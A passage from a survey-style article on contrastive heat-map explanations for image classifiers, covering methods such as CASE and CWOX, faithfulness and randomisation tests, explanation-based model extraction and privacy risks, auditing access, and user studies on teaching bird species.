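With the ordinary map, keeping the positive regions raised the second class's relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461, but keeping the negative regions also raised it, to 0.402. Blurring removes evidence for both classes, which tends to push their relative probability towards one half, so the class with the lower initial probability can gain from almost any blurring. The gap between keeping the positive regions and keeping the negative ones is therefore a better measure. For the second class, that gap is 0.059 with the ordinary map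 and 0.560 with weighted contrast. Blurring regions at random would have shown how much of the rise came from blurring itself, but neither study reports doing so.

Ordinary maps did worst on birds. Wang and Wang also tested aircraft, food, flowers and cars, where keeping the positive regions of the ordinary map raised the second class to between 0.54 and 0.67. Ordinary Grad-CAM therefore carries some information about what separates two classes. Weighted contrast did better on all four, reaching 0.80 to 0.89.

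Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected", because the weighted map follows the gradient of a probability and the test measures a probability. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a neutral ranking. However, the gradient describes tiny changes to the picture, while the test blurs large parts of it, so the weighted map could have failed. The ordinary map for the albatross also kept the regions that favoured the fulmar, which is a flaw regardless of the overlap between method and measure.

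### What failed to reproduce and what carried over

The heat maps in the reproduction had much larger negative areas than those in the original paper. In every ordinary Grad-CAM map that Eriksson and colleagues selected, the negative areas were also larger than the positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite for ordinary maps. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe this step. Readers who judge the maps by eye could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which paper they read, even though the blurring results agree.

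Wang and Wang's equation for their other test, which moved every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign, was also wrong because it swapped the minimum and maximum in the limits on pixel values. They also told Eriksson and colleagues that they had moved pixels by up to three thousandths, not the one thousandth in their paper. With the corrected equation and the larger limit, weighted contrast again raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than the ordinary gradient did.

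Eriksson and colleagues also tried the method on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. Most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense, because Grad-CAM relies on a position in a late layer corresponding to the same place in the picture, and in a transformer it need not. Attention rollout worked better. It multiplies together the weights with which patches draw on one another, layer by layer, to trace information back to the original patches. For a dish that the network labelled as either pad thai or rice, rollout marked the noodles for one label and the rice for the other. Starting from the probability instead of the logit made the maps more detailed. Contrasting classes thus still worked on transformers, but only with a different way of locating the evidence. This conclusion rests on a few example pictures, since they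 did not repeat the blurring test on transformers.

### When one class dominates

Both blurring tests left out photographs with one dominant class, where the case for an ordinary map is strongest, so Eriksson and colleagues ran the test again on photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The most probable class started with a probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions lowered it to 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. The two kinds of map looked the same when the second class had almost no probability.

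A score of 0.985 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the positive regions could not have shown much difference. The negative regions had more room to differ, and keeping only those lowered the class score to 0.442 with the ordinary map and to 0.351 with weighted contrast.

The similarity of the maps also depends less on the network's confidence than on how it divides the remaining probability. In these photographs, the second class was often about as improbable as the third. When that happens, weighted contrast averages over many classes, whose attributions largely cancel out. The invented spoonbill network is just as confident, but the flamingo is its only serious rival, so weighted contrast still removes the plumage. A user who names the flamingo gets that contrast however the network divides the remaining probability. Eriksson and colleagues note that contrasting the correct class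 with the one the network returned would be useful after a confident mistake.

### How much two maps overlap

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much a map changes with the class. For each photograph, they made one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, then calculated what share of their top 5 per cent of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passes on a given network if the median share is significantly below one half. This is a lenient standard, because two random selections of 5 per cent would share only about 5 per cent of their pixels.

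The table shows the results for networks trained on ImageNet. The other four baselines also build heat maps by weighting feature maps. The last column repeats the DenseNet test with a different layer.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
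| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM's p-values on ResNet and VGG were 1 to the precision given, which leaves little doubt that its maps for those two networks overlap by more than half. Failing a significance test does not by itself prove such overlap.

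On DenseNet, Grad-CAM passes at the last convolution but fails at the normalisation layer just before the final pooling, as it does on the other networks. For a typical class, fewer than 20 filters were active in the convolution, compared with around 1,050 in the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues conclude that the convolution's few active filters are especially specific to each class. Another possible explanation is that Grad-CAM passes there because it sees little of the evidence. DenseNet feeds the feature maps of earlier layers directly to later ones, so the last convolution supplies only a small part of what the classifier uses. The normalisation layer contains all of it, including the evidence that the classes share.

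CASE, their own method, tries to remove the shared evidence. It starts from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network returns each label for pictures of each class in a validation set. The three classes that the network most often confuses with P form the contrast set $V$. If $\gamma_k$ is the gradient of class $k$'s score with respect to the feature maps, CASE averages the gradients of the $K$ classes in $V$ and removes the part of P's gradient that points in the same direction:

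$$\bar\gamma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v\in V}\gamma_v, \qquad \gamma_P^{\perp} = \gamma_P - \frac{\langle \gamma_P,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product of two gradients, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CASE then weights the feature maps by what is left of the gradient and builds the heat map much as Grad-CAM does.

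This projection gives different results from subtracting the rival's evidence. In the spoonbill network, the weights for plumage, bill and neck are (2, 2, 0) for the spoonbill and (2, 0, 3) for the flamingo. With the flamingo as the only rival, the fraction in the formula is 4/13, and the projection leaves weights of about (1.38, 2, −0.92). Multiplying these by the filter responses gives the plumage 4.15 points and the bill 4.00. The plumage still ranks first, although it supports both birds equally. Subtraction gives the plumage 0 points and the bill 4. Adding 5 to all three classes' weights for the bill leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the projection's scores to −0.16 for the plumage and 3.74 for the bill.

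CASE passes the overlap test partly because of how it is constructed. Suppose P and Q are each other's only contrast class, and the cosine between their gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree, is $c$. After the projection, the cosine is exactly $-c$. Two classes with a similarity of 0.9 end up at −0.9, so more similar classes get more opposed gradients. With three classes in each contrast set the result is less exact, but Williamson and colleagues found that the size of the set made little difference to the overlap. Max contrast, whose maps for the top two classes are exact opposites, would pass even more easily, and so would a method that marked pixels at random. The test is therefore good evidence that many ordinary maps barely change with the class, but weak evidence that CASE marks the right pixels.

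Williamson and colleagues tested the pixels themselves by covering the top 5 per cent and measuring how far P's probability fell. They report that three baselines did significantly better than CASE on VGG, but their figures support this for only two. The average fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, while the third baseline, Grad-CAM++, did worse than CASE at 0.102. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than two of the five baselines, and on ResNet and DenseNet no difference was significant.

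Williamson and colleagues reply that covering shared evidence can lower P's probability more than covering the evidence that separates it from Q. That is reasonable, but it means this test cannot establish that CASE found the separating evidence. Zhang and colleagues' measure for Finer-CAM comes closer because it subtracts the fall in the rival's probability from the fall in P's. Finer-CAM scored 0.112 on the 200 bird species, compared with 0.101 for Grad-CAM, and 0.060 on cars, compared with 0.055. These gains are far smaller than those in the blurring test. One likely reason is that a rival's probability cannot fall much further when it is already near zero, so the score mostly reflects the fall in P's. The blurring test avoids this by using only photographs with a serious second candidate and a measure based on the margin.

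### Who picks the rival

If close rivals change the explanation and distant ones mostly do not, whoever picks the rival class Q strongly influences what the explanation shows. Besides the user's own choice and the runner-up, Xie and colleagues list an option from Wang and Vasconcelos, who used a smaller model's label, which could stand in for a less expert person's guess.

The runner-up can be a poor choice when a picture contains several objects. In one photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left, ResNet50 gave these probabilities:

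| Cello | Acoustic guitar | Banjo | Violin | Electric guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.839 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The runner-up to "cello" is "acoustic guitar", which is the other instrument in the image, so contrasting the two mainly shows where the cello is. Someone who wants to know what makes it a cello would more naturally ask about the violin, which ranks fourth. Weighted contrast does not solve this problem, because the violin has only 13 per cent of the probability not assigned to "cello", while the guitars and the banjo have 78 per cent.

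Xie and colleagues' method, CWOX, sorts the likely labels into groups before contrasting them. It runs the network on a large set of pictures, usually the training set, and records the top labels for each. A program for finding topics in documents then treats each list as a short document and groups labels that often occur together. This puts "cello" with "violin", and "banjo" with the two guitar labels. It also puts "screwdriver" near "syringe", although they are far apart in the hierarchy of meanings behind ImageNet's classes.

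For a new photograph, CWOX makes its maps in two stages. It first subtracts the map for all other groups from each group's map, which shows where the object is. Then, within each group, it subtracts the map for the other labels from each label's map and keeps only the part inside the region from the first stage. In the cello photograph, the first stage separated the two instruments. The second marked the bottom of the cello's body as evidence for "cello" and the middle of its strings as evidence for "violin".

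Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the marked pixels in order. After each deletion, they multiplied the probability of the label by one minus the probability of its rivals. This score should fall quickly if the marked pixels distinguish the label from its rivals, giving a smaller area under the curve. With Grad-CAM maps of ResNet50, contrasting each label with all the other top labels reduced the average area by only 5 per cent compared with ordinary maps, while contrasting within groups, as CWOX does, reduced it by 23 per cent. This suggests that choosing a rival badly can lose most of the benefit of naming one. However, the comparison favours CWOX because the rivals in the score came from the same groups that CWOX had used to make its maps.

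The groups can also include classes that often appear in the same photograph but are not easily mistaken for each other, such as "mouse" and "computer keyboard". A contrast between these two again shows where each object is.

Choosing a rival class requires little or no access to the network. A user can name one without any access, and choosing the runner-up requires only a ranked list of labels. CWOX's groups require the top labels for many pictures, and CASE's confusion matrix requires the network's labels and the correct ones. Both CWOX's groups and CASE's contrast sets come from the network's general behaviour, so they can miss an unusual rival in a particular photograph. CASE uses the same contrast set for every picture of a class, whereas CWOX at least limits its groups to the labels that are likely for each picture.

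### One beagle, two rivals

Visser and colleagues show how the explanation can change with the rival class while P stays the same. They extracted ten visual concepts from a ResNet50's responses to beagles, then used integrated gradients to divide the logit margin among the concepts, starting from a baseline with no concepts present. The rivals were the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, and the Rhodesian ridgeback, which it confuses with the beagle less often.

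When the rival was the foxhound, several concepts that strongly raised the beagle logit also raised the foxhound logit, so their effects partly cancelled out. One concept that ranked high when "beagle" was explained alone mattered much less in this contrast, but mattered more against the ridgeback. Another of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound, although an ordinary ranking would have presented it as evidence for "beagle". More of the ten concepts supported the beagle against the ridgeback than against the foxhound, which may be why the network separates the beagle from the ridgeback more easily.

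Even with the foxhound named as the rival, the two concepts that mattered most to the contrast still contained much that was typical of any dog. When Visser and colleagues altered them, the margin between dogs in general and all other classes also changed considerably. A user could therefore mistake a general dog feature for one that separates the two breeds.

Visser and colleagues also removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random concepts did. Their ranking's advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival. Similarly, in the photographs with one dominant class, the ordinary and weighted maps differed mainly in their negative regions. Much of what naming a rival adds may therefore be the evidence in the picture for Q, which an explanation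 of P alone can easily miss or mistake for evidence for P.

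## Does internal access make an explanation more faithful?

An explanation can change with the choice of rival class and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how convincing an explanation is from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a model's output. For a convolutional network, "the reasoning" could mean the function from images to class scores, which anyone with access to the scores can probe. A user who wants to know what in the photograph put the spoonbill ahead of the flamingo is asking about this function. "The reasoning" could also mean the computation that produces the scores, with its particular filters and weights, which is what an engineer looking for a filter to retrain wants to know about.

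### Two networks with the same outputs

If we double all the weights that feed the bill filter in the invented spoonbill network, along with the filter's constant, the filter's response doubles at every position, because the cut-off at zero does not interfere with doubling. If we then halve the weights that the classes give to this filter, it contributes exactly what it did before for every possible photograph.

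| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Average response of the bill filter | 2 | 4 |
| Its weight for the spoonbill | 2 | 1 |
| Its contribution to the margin over the flamingo | 4 | 4 |
| Average response of the plumage filter | 3 | 3 |
| Most active filter | Plumage | Bill |
| Margin over the flamingo | 4 | 4 |

Methods that rely on queries return the same explanation for both networks. So does Grad-CAM at this layer, because it multiplies each feature map by an averaged gradient, and doubling the map halved its gradient. But ranking filters by activity now puts the bill filter above the plumage filter. Tariq and colleagues identified filter 504 as the most active of the filters behind a blackbird's wrong label, and that ranking depended partly on such scales. Switching a filter off avoids the problem because zero is the same on any scale.

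The scale of a filter's responses also affects which additions their minimum-incorrect method chooses, because the method penalizes each addition by its size. Suppose the spoonbill network had a fourth filter, for a black bill tip, with a weight of 2 for the flamingo and a response of zero to this photograph. Adding just over 4/3 to the neck filter's response would make the flamingo score highest, while the bill-tip filter would need just over 2, so the method picks the neck. If the neck filter's scale is doubled and its weights are halved, the neck needs just over 8/3, and the method picks the bill tip instead. The explanation of what would have made this a flamingo therefore changes even though the network's outputs stay the same. Dividing each addition by the filter's typical response over many photographs would remove this dependence on scale.

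### A virtue or a blind spot

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires what Grad-CAM achieved here. Under its axiom of implementation invariance, two networks that return equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical attributions. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so different parameter values can produce the same function, and the paper describes it as undesirable for explanations to depend on which values a network has. Gradients with respect to the input satisfy the axiom automatically. The axiom remains a standard requirement, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its method meets it.

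Relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same scores. The rescaling does not change its explanation, but suppose a designer replaces the plumage filter with two copies whose weights for the spoonbill are 3 and −1. Together they contribute 9 − 3 = 6 points, as the single filter did. The common rule that counts only positive weights ignores the −3, so it divides the spoonbill's ten points between plumage and bill in the ratio 9 to 4 instead of 6 to 4. The plumage then receives 6.9 points instead of 6.

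Jacovi and Goldberg find that many researchers who study language models make a similar assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption but don't defend it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject it. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's activations layer by layer. On their view, an explanation that is the same for every network with the same outputs can miss real differences between those networks. The earlier network with a mixed filter for plumage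 and bill had the same outputs as the original, but an engineer repairing the two would find that they behave differently. Switching off the bill filter in the original leaves the spoonbill and the flamingo tied, while switching off the mixed filter in the other network puts the flamingo six points ahead.

Which view is right depends on how the network was changed. A filter's scale is arbitrary, like the choice between inches and centimetres, so it would be odd to say that the rescaled network recognises spoonbills differently. Read literally, though, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition implies that it does, because its activations are different. A good account of the mechanism should ignore the rescaling but show whether a filter mixes plumage and bill. Internal access makes such an account possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ranking filters by activity fails because the ranking can change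 when a filter is rescaled, and Grad-CAM, which adds all the filters into one map, returns the same map with or without the mixing.

### Comparing methods that read the internals

For heat maps, published comparisons mostly test faithfulness to the function. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose a score for contrastive maps. They black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps, from 10 to 90 per cent of the picture, and measure the remaining gap between two probabilities:

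$$\text{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\big[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with the top share $\alpha$ of its pixels removed, and AUC is the area under the curve as $\alpha$ grows. A is the class the network chose, and B is the most probable other class from the same family, such as another kind of car.

The paper is ambiguous about which class the map explains. It says the map shows why the network predicted B over A, but A is the predicted class, and the paper's worked example of contrastive Grad-CAM marks the evidence for A over B. A good map would score high if it marks evidence for B, because removing that evidence should leave A well ahead. But if the map marks evidence for A, removing it should eliminate A's lead, so a good map would score low and readers would have to reverse the ranking. Elisha and colleagues treat high scores as better.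 Their ordinary deletion test, which tracks a single class, supports this interpretation of the scores, since it ranks the same three methods above the same two.

These are the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | What it reads inside the network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | Activations and gradients at several layers | 25.07 |
| Grad-CAM | One layer's feature maps and gradients | 22.64 |
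| Score-CAM | One layer's feature maps, which it uses as masks | 22.10 |
| SHAP, gradient version | Gradients at the pixels | 15.91 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the pixels | 13.48 |

All five methods need internal access, yet the best score is almost twice the worst, so access alone does not determine their ranking. (SHAP also has versions that only query the model, but Elisha and colleagues used one that needs gradients.) The ranking was the same on ConvNeXt, the other convolutional network they tested.

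The methods that use feature maps beat those that use only pixel gradients. This may be because feature maps highlight compact regions while pixel gradients highlight scattered pixels, rather than because looking deeper into the network makes a map more faithful. Elisha and colleagues themselves attribute the low score of integrated gradients to its diffuse maps. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more fine-grained noise in maps from methods with internal access than in those from query-only methods. On ImageNet, the methods with internal access were faster but scored lower on faithfulness. GEEX had matched integrated gradients on small images without internal access.

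There are other reasons to read the scores cautiously. A map that marked only empty background would score well, because blacking out the background leaves A's lead intact. The tables include no random map for comparison. Three of the four researchers also helped design iterated integrated attributions, which came only third on ResNet-50 under an older contrastive measure from Xie and colleagues. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed, but the disagreement could equally count against the new one.

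A test with a known right answer avoids some of these problems. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) explain models that predict whether a logical formula is true. They compute each input's responsibility exactly, as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before this one becomes decisive. In "true or true", each input has a responsibility of one half.

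One test used formulae in which making an input true can push the result either way. B-ReX, a query-only relative of ReX, identified the most responsible inputs in 34 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Plain gradients did so in 23 to 40 per cent. KernelSHAP, which is also query-only, and multiplying each gradient by its input, which needs internal access, both stayed below 4 per cent. The comparison favours B-ReX, because the same team built it to approximate the definition of responsibility used to determine the correct answers. Still, KernelSHAP's poor result shows that being query-only does not determine how a method ranks. The correct answers also come from the formulae, so the test does not measure whether an explanation reflects how a model computes its result.

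### What a deletion test can reward

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight common tests of faithfulness in one form. Each compares the model's score $s$ for an input $x$ with its scores for altered inputs $x'$, judges the comparisons by a rule $\ell_e$ that depends on the explanation $e$, and combines the judgements:

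$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x'}\big[\,\ell_e\big(s(x),\,s(x')\big)\,\big]$$

In most of the tests, $\mathcal{A}$ is an average that depends on the model only through the model's scores, so an explanation gets the same result on any two networks that compute the same function. An explanation therefore gets no credit for describing the network's mechanism correctly. Internal access may help a method find a heat map that does well on the test, but a query-only method that produced the same map would do equally well.

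*LibraGrad* (2024), which presents a method that needs internal access, argues that query-only methods can amount to optimising the measures researchers use to judge them. This is some reason to discount ReX's lead over Grad-CAM, but it does not show that methods with internal access would win on a neutral test.

The tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three such tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Even within one test, the ranking can depend on the score used. Suppose a test keeps only the part of the spoonbill photograph cited in an explanation. The plumage ranks higher if the score is the spoonbill's logit, which is 6 for the plumage and 4 for the bill, but the bill ranks higher if the score is the spoonbill's probability or its margin over the flamingo.

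Researchers have to intervene on a network's mechanism to test a claim about it, as Tariq and colleagues did when they switched off the selected filters. They therefore need internal access both to make such a claim and to check it.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, in which they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and computed the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, researchers may randomise the whole network, single layers, or one layer after another from the top or the bottom.

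*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts the best-known result, that Guided Backpropagation fails when tested for dependence on the learned weights. Yet it beat the contrastive relevance maps in Gu and colleagues' covering test on VGG-16, so a map can do well on a covering test while depending little on those weights.

Recent methods vary widely on this check. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents SEAMS, a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. After full randomisation of the network's weights, the maps for 100 ImageNet photographs had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the regions selected before and after shared about 4 per cent of their combined area. The maps therefore depended on the learned weights, despite their edge-like appearance.

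*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite for SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation. Randomising the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 left SplitLRP's maps almost unchanged, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures where 1 means identical. The paper treats this check as only complementary, because randomising from the top has known shortcomings.

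For contrastive explanations, however, the top of the network is the most important part to randomise, because only the final weights distinguish P from Q. The SplitLRP result resembles the earlier finding that ordinary relevance maps look nearly the same for every class. The difference between two such maps might still depend on the final weights, so researchers should run the randomisation check on that difference.

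A method can pass the randomisation check without internal access. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses masks to explain how similar a network rates two pictures, such as a bee and a fly, and its maps lost their structure once a single layer's weights were randomised. Passing also proves little, since a method that drew new random noise each time would pass. Because randomising changes both the function and the computation, the check cannot show which of them a map describes.

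### What explanations give away

Owners have commercial reasons to keep internals secret, and even releasing gradients can defeat the purpose. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. The simplest case is a linear classifier, where the gradient of the margin with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x (z_P - z_Q) = w_P - w_Q$$

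A contrastive gradient map of this classifier is the difference between the two classes' weights. Someone who requests the map for every rival class gets all these differences and can work out the constants from the scores. They can then reproduce the classifier's probabilities for any input.

Networks with hidden layers take more queries. Oksuz and colleagues report a result by Milli and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, an outsider can recover a network with one hidden layer of $h$ rectified linear units using a number of gradient queries proportional to $h \log h$. With labels, the number must be at least proportional to $h$ times the number of inputs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger networks, using gradients cut the number of queries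 about tenfold, though the target accuracy was lower. Part of the saving comes from the size of each answer, since the gradient for a 28-by-28 image contains 784 numbers, while a label only picks one of ten digits.

Less detailed explanations can also leak information about a model. Oksuz and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues trained copies of a classifier on its heat maps as well as its predictions. This improved the copies' accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on two collections of small colour photographs, but by less than 2 points on images of digits and clothes. Counterfactuals reveal points close to the boundary between two classes, and a counterfactual of the counterfactual gives a point on the other side of that boundary.

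Heat maps can also compromise the privacy of the people in the pictures. Zhao and colleagues used them to help reconstruct private images, and maps for several classes of the same image increased the risk. If someone intercepted a hospital's explanations, answers to "why not Q?" for several diagnoses might therefore reveal more of a patient's scan than a single map would.

Withholding explanations closes only some of these routes. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attackers can often derive explanations from predictions alone, as GEEX does. They also warn that many studies changed the attack method along with the explanation, so it is often unclear how much of the leakage is due to the explanation itself.

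### Explanations that the owner computes

A model's owner can keep the weights secret, compute explanations internally and hand out only the results. The law sometimes requires owners to give explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation, under which these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An owner may have an incentive to give harmless-sounding reasons instead, so recipients need some way to check them.

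Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether a group of users could do this by pooling their results. They treat an explanation of an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to imitate the model $f$ there. The explanation's error, and the smallest share of the data that any region contains, are

$$\Pr_{x'}\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big], \qquad \lambda = \inf_x \Pr_{x'}\big[x' \in R_x\big]$$

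The users can estimate the error only if other people's inputs fall inside the same regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of inputs they need grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. If a region contains only one picture in a million, the users need millions of pictures.

For images, the regions may be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a data set of three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions. At some points, any linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, that coverage is below one part in $10^{373}$. Real photographs do not lie on nested spheres, but a gradient map of one photograph is still unlikely to describe the network's behaviour on any other.

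This result concerns users who receive randomly drawn cases. Someone who can choose the queries can check an explanation much more easily, because they can submit altered copies of a photograph, which all lie close to it. If the owner's map attributes the spoonbill's lead to the bill, an outsider with access to the scores can cover the bill and measure the lead again. This checks the map against altered pictures rather than natural ones, so it is a weaker test than the one Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider, but it could expose an invented explanation.

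*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to check, a cryptographic protocol that addresses the risk that an owner uses one model for predictions and a more innocuous one for explanations.

1. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. A customer submits an input and a random number. The owner combines this with a secret random number chosen earlier, so neither side controls the altered inputs that LIME will use.
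3. The owner returns the prediction, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs.
4. The customer checks the proof, which covers the altered inputs, the model's outputs for them and the fit of LIME's linear formula.

Producing a proof for standard LIME took up to about 90 seconds, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs. An image classifier is far larger, and the proof would have to cover its output for each of several hundred altered images. In principle, the same approach could certify a Grad-CAM map, which is also a fixed calculation on committed weights, so that outsiders could rely on an explanation drawn from internals they cannot see.

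The proof shows only that the owner followed the procedure, not that LIME is faithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could train a model to make biased predictions while producing explanations that look harmless. Preventing that would require a further proof about how the owner trained the model.

### The access auditors need

*XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that correct explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the theoretical worst cases remained discouraging. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, which is a serious gap when the model's owner supplies the explanations.

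Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its full specification, its parameters or even its training data. They do not specify exactly which kinds of access the auditor needs. The 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* takes a similar position, as its title indicates. Oksuz and colleagues, however, recommend restricting auditors' privileges because privileged access is one way information leaks.

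These recommendations are compatible if the auditor's access matches the claim being checked. To check that the bill made the network score spoonbill above flamingo, an auditor needs unrounded scores for both classes and the freedom to submit altered pictures. To check a claim about a filter, the auditor needs to see the filter's activations and be able to switch it off, which the owner could allow on its own computers without handing over the weights. An auditor who suspects that the owner trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations may also need the training data and a record of the training.

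## Do contrastive explanations help people?

Unlike an auditor, most people who receive an explanation can only look at it. The explanation might make them more satisfied with the system, teach them to tell the two classes apart, or help them predict the network's output and notice its mistakes. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a picture could teach a student the real difference between two birds but hide the fact that the network had relied on the branches behind them.

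Researchers seldom test whether contrastive explanations help people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations reported any evaluation with users. Feghahati and colleagues, for example, tested CDeepEx only in computational experiments, without human participants.

### Satisfaction

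Tariq and colleagues asked 30 people with limited knowledge of computer vision and 10 experts who regularly train networks to compare three methods of explaining a bird classifier's decisions. For each of 10 test photographs, participants saw the network's label and explanations of why it had not chosen a similar species. They rated each method for understandability, usefulness and confidence. The table gives the average ratings in that order.

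| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 3.9, 3.8, 4.0 | 4.5, 4.2, 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.7, 3.6, 3.6 | 3.7, 3.5, 3.6 |
| SCOUT | 3.4, 3.1, 3.3 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.8 |

The paper describes a scale from 0 to 4, which cannot produce an average of 4.5. A scale from 1 to 5 could, but then the paper's description is wrong. Non-experts rated the filters only 0.2 points more understandable than Grad-CAM on average, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. The experts' preference was clearer, but there were only ten experts.

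Both groups rated SCOUT below Grad-CAM, even though only SCOUT contrasts two named classes. Naming a rival class was therefore not enough to satisfy people. However, the published examples show SCOUT's map for only one photograph, while the method normally pairs it with a matching region in a photograph of the rival class. The filter explanations did include pictures of other birds, and users may have liked those pictures rather than the filters. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the network better.

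### Learning to tell two birds apart

Teaching experiments measure what people can do after seeing explanations. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues tested their region-swapping method on 26 graduate students in machine learning. Each session covered two bird species, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. When a student chose the wrong species in training, the program highlighted the regions that distinguished the bird from a bird of the species the student had picked. Students then classified 78.8 per cent of the test photographs correctly without help, compared with 74.3 per cent after training with Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 per cent after being told only that they were wrong.

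These differences could easily be due to chance. The confidence level was 87 per cent for the advantage over no explanation, short of the usual 95, and only 51 per cent for the advantage over Grad-CAM. In a smaller test, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning also did better with explanations, with 72.4 per cent correct compared with 61.7 per cent without them.

Wang and Vasconcelos objected that learners could have used cues outside the highlighted regions. In their own test, they darkened the rest of each picture and chose two warblers that colour alone does not separate. After studying ten pairs of pictures with SCOUT's regions lit, learners classified 95 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 77 per cent for learners who saw the whole pictures and 60 per cent for those who saw random regions. Directing attention to the right places therefore helped, but the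 test covered only one pair of species. It also had no group that learned from ordinary heat maps, so it cannot show that the contrast helped.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports a much broader test, in which 25 online workers learned to tell apart 155 pairs of species labelled "class A" and "class B". Its method adapts Goyal and colleagues' swaps so that they tend to replace a region with one showing the same body part, such as a wing with a wing. Learners scored 80.5 per cent with this method, 77.4 with SCOUT and 76.7 with the original swaps. A second run used pictures on which the new method matched body parts better than the other two did. The scores, in the same order, were 82.1, 62.8 and 64.3 per cent. Because the pictures favoured the new method, the second run does not rank the methods fairly, but it does suggest that mismatched regions confuse learners. Neither run included learners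 who saw no explanations.

The body-part matching relies on a separate network, so the method may not choose the swap that would raise the classifier's probability for Q the most. When each explanation drew on only one photograph of Q, as in the teaching test, adding the matching raised the average number of swaps needed to change the label from 5.5 to 6.8. The explanations that taught people best therefore showed less directly what influenced the classifier, which makes the matching worthwhile for teaching people about birds but not for checking the network.

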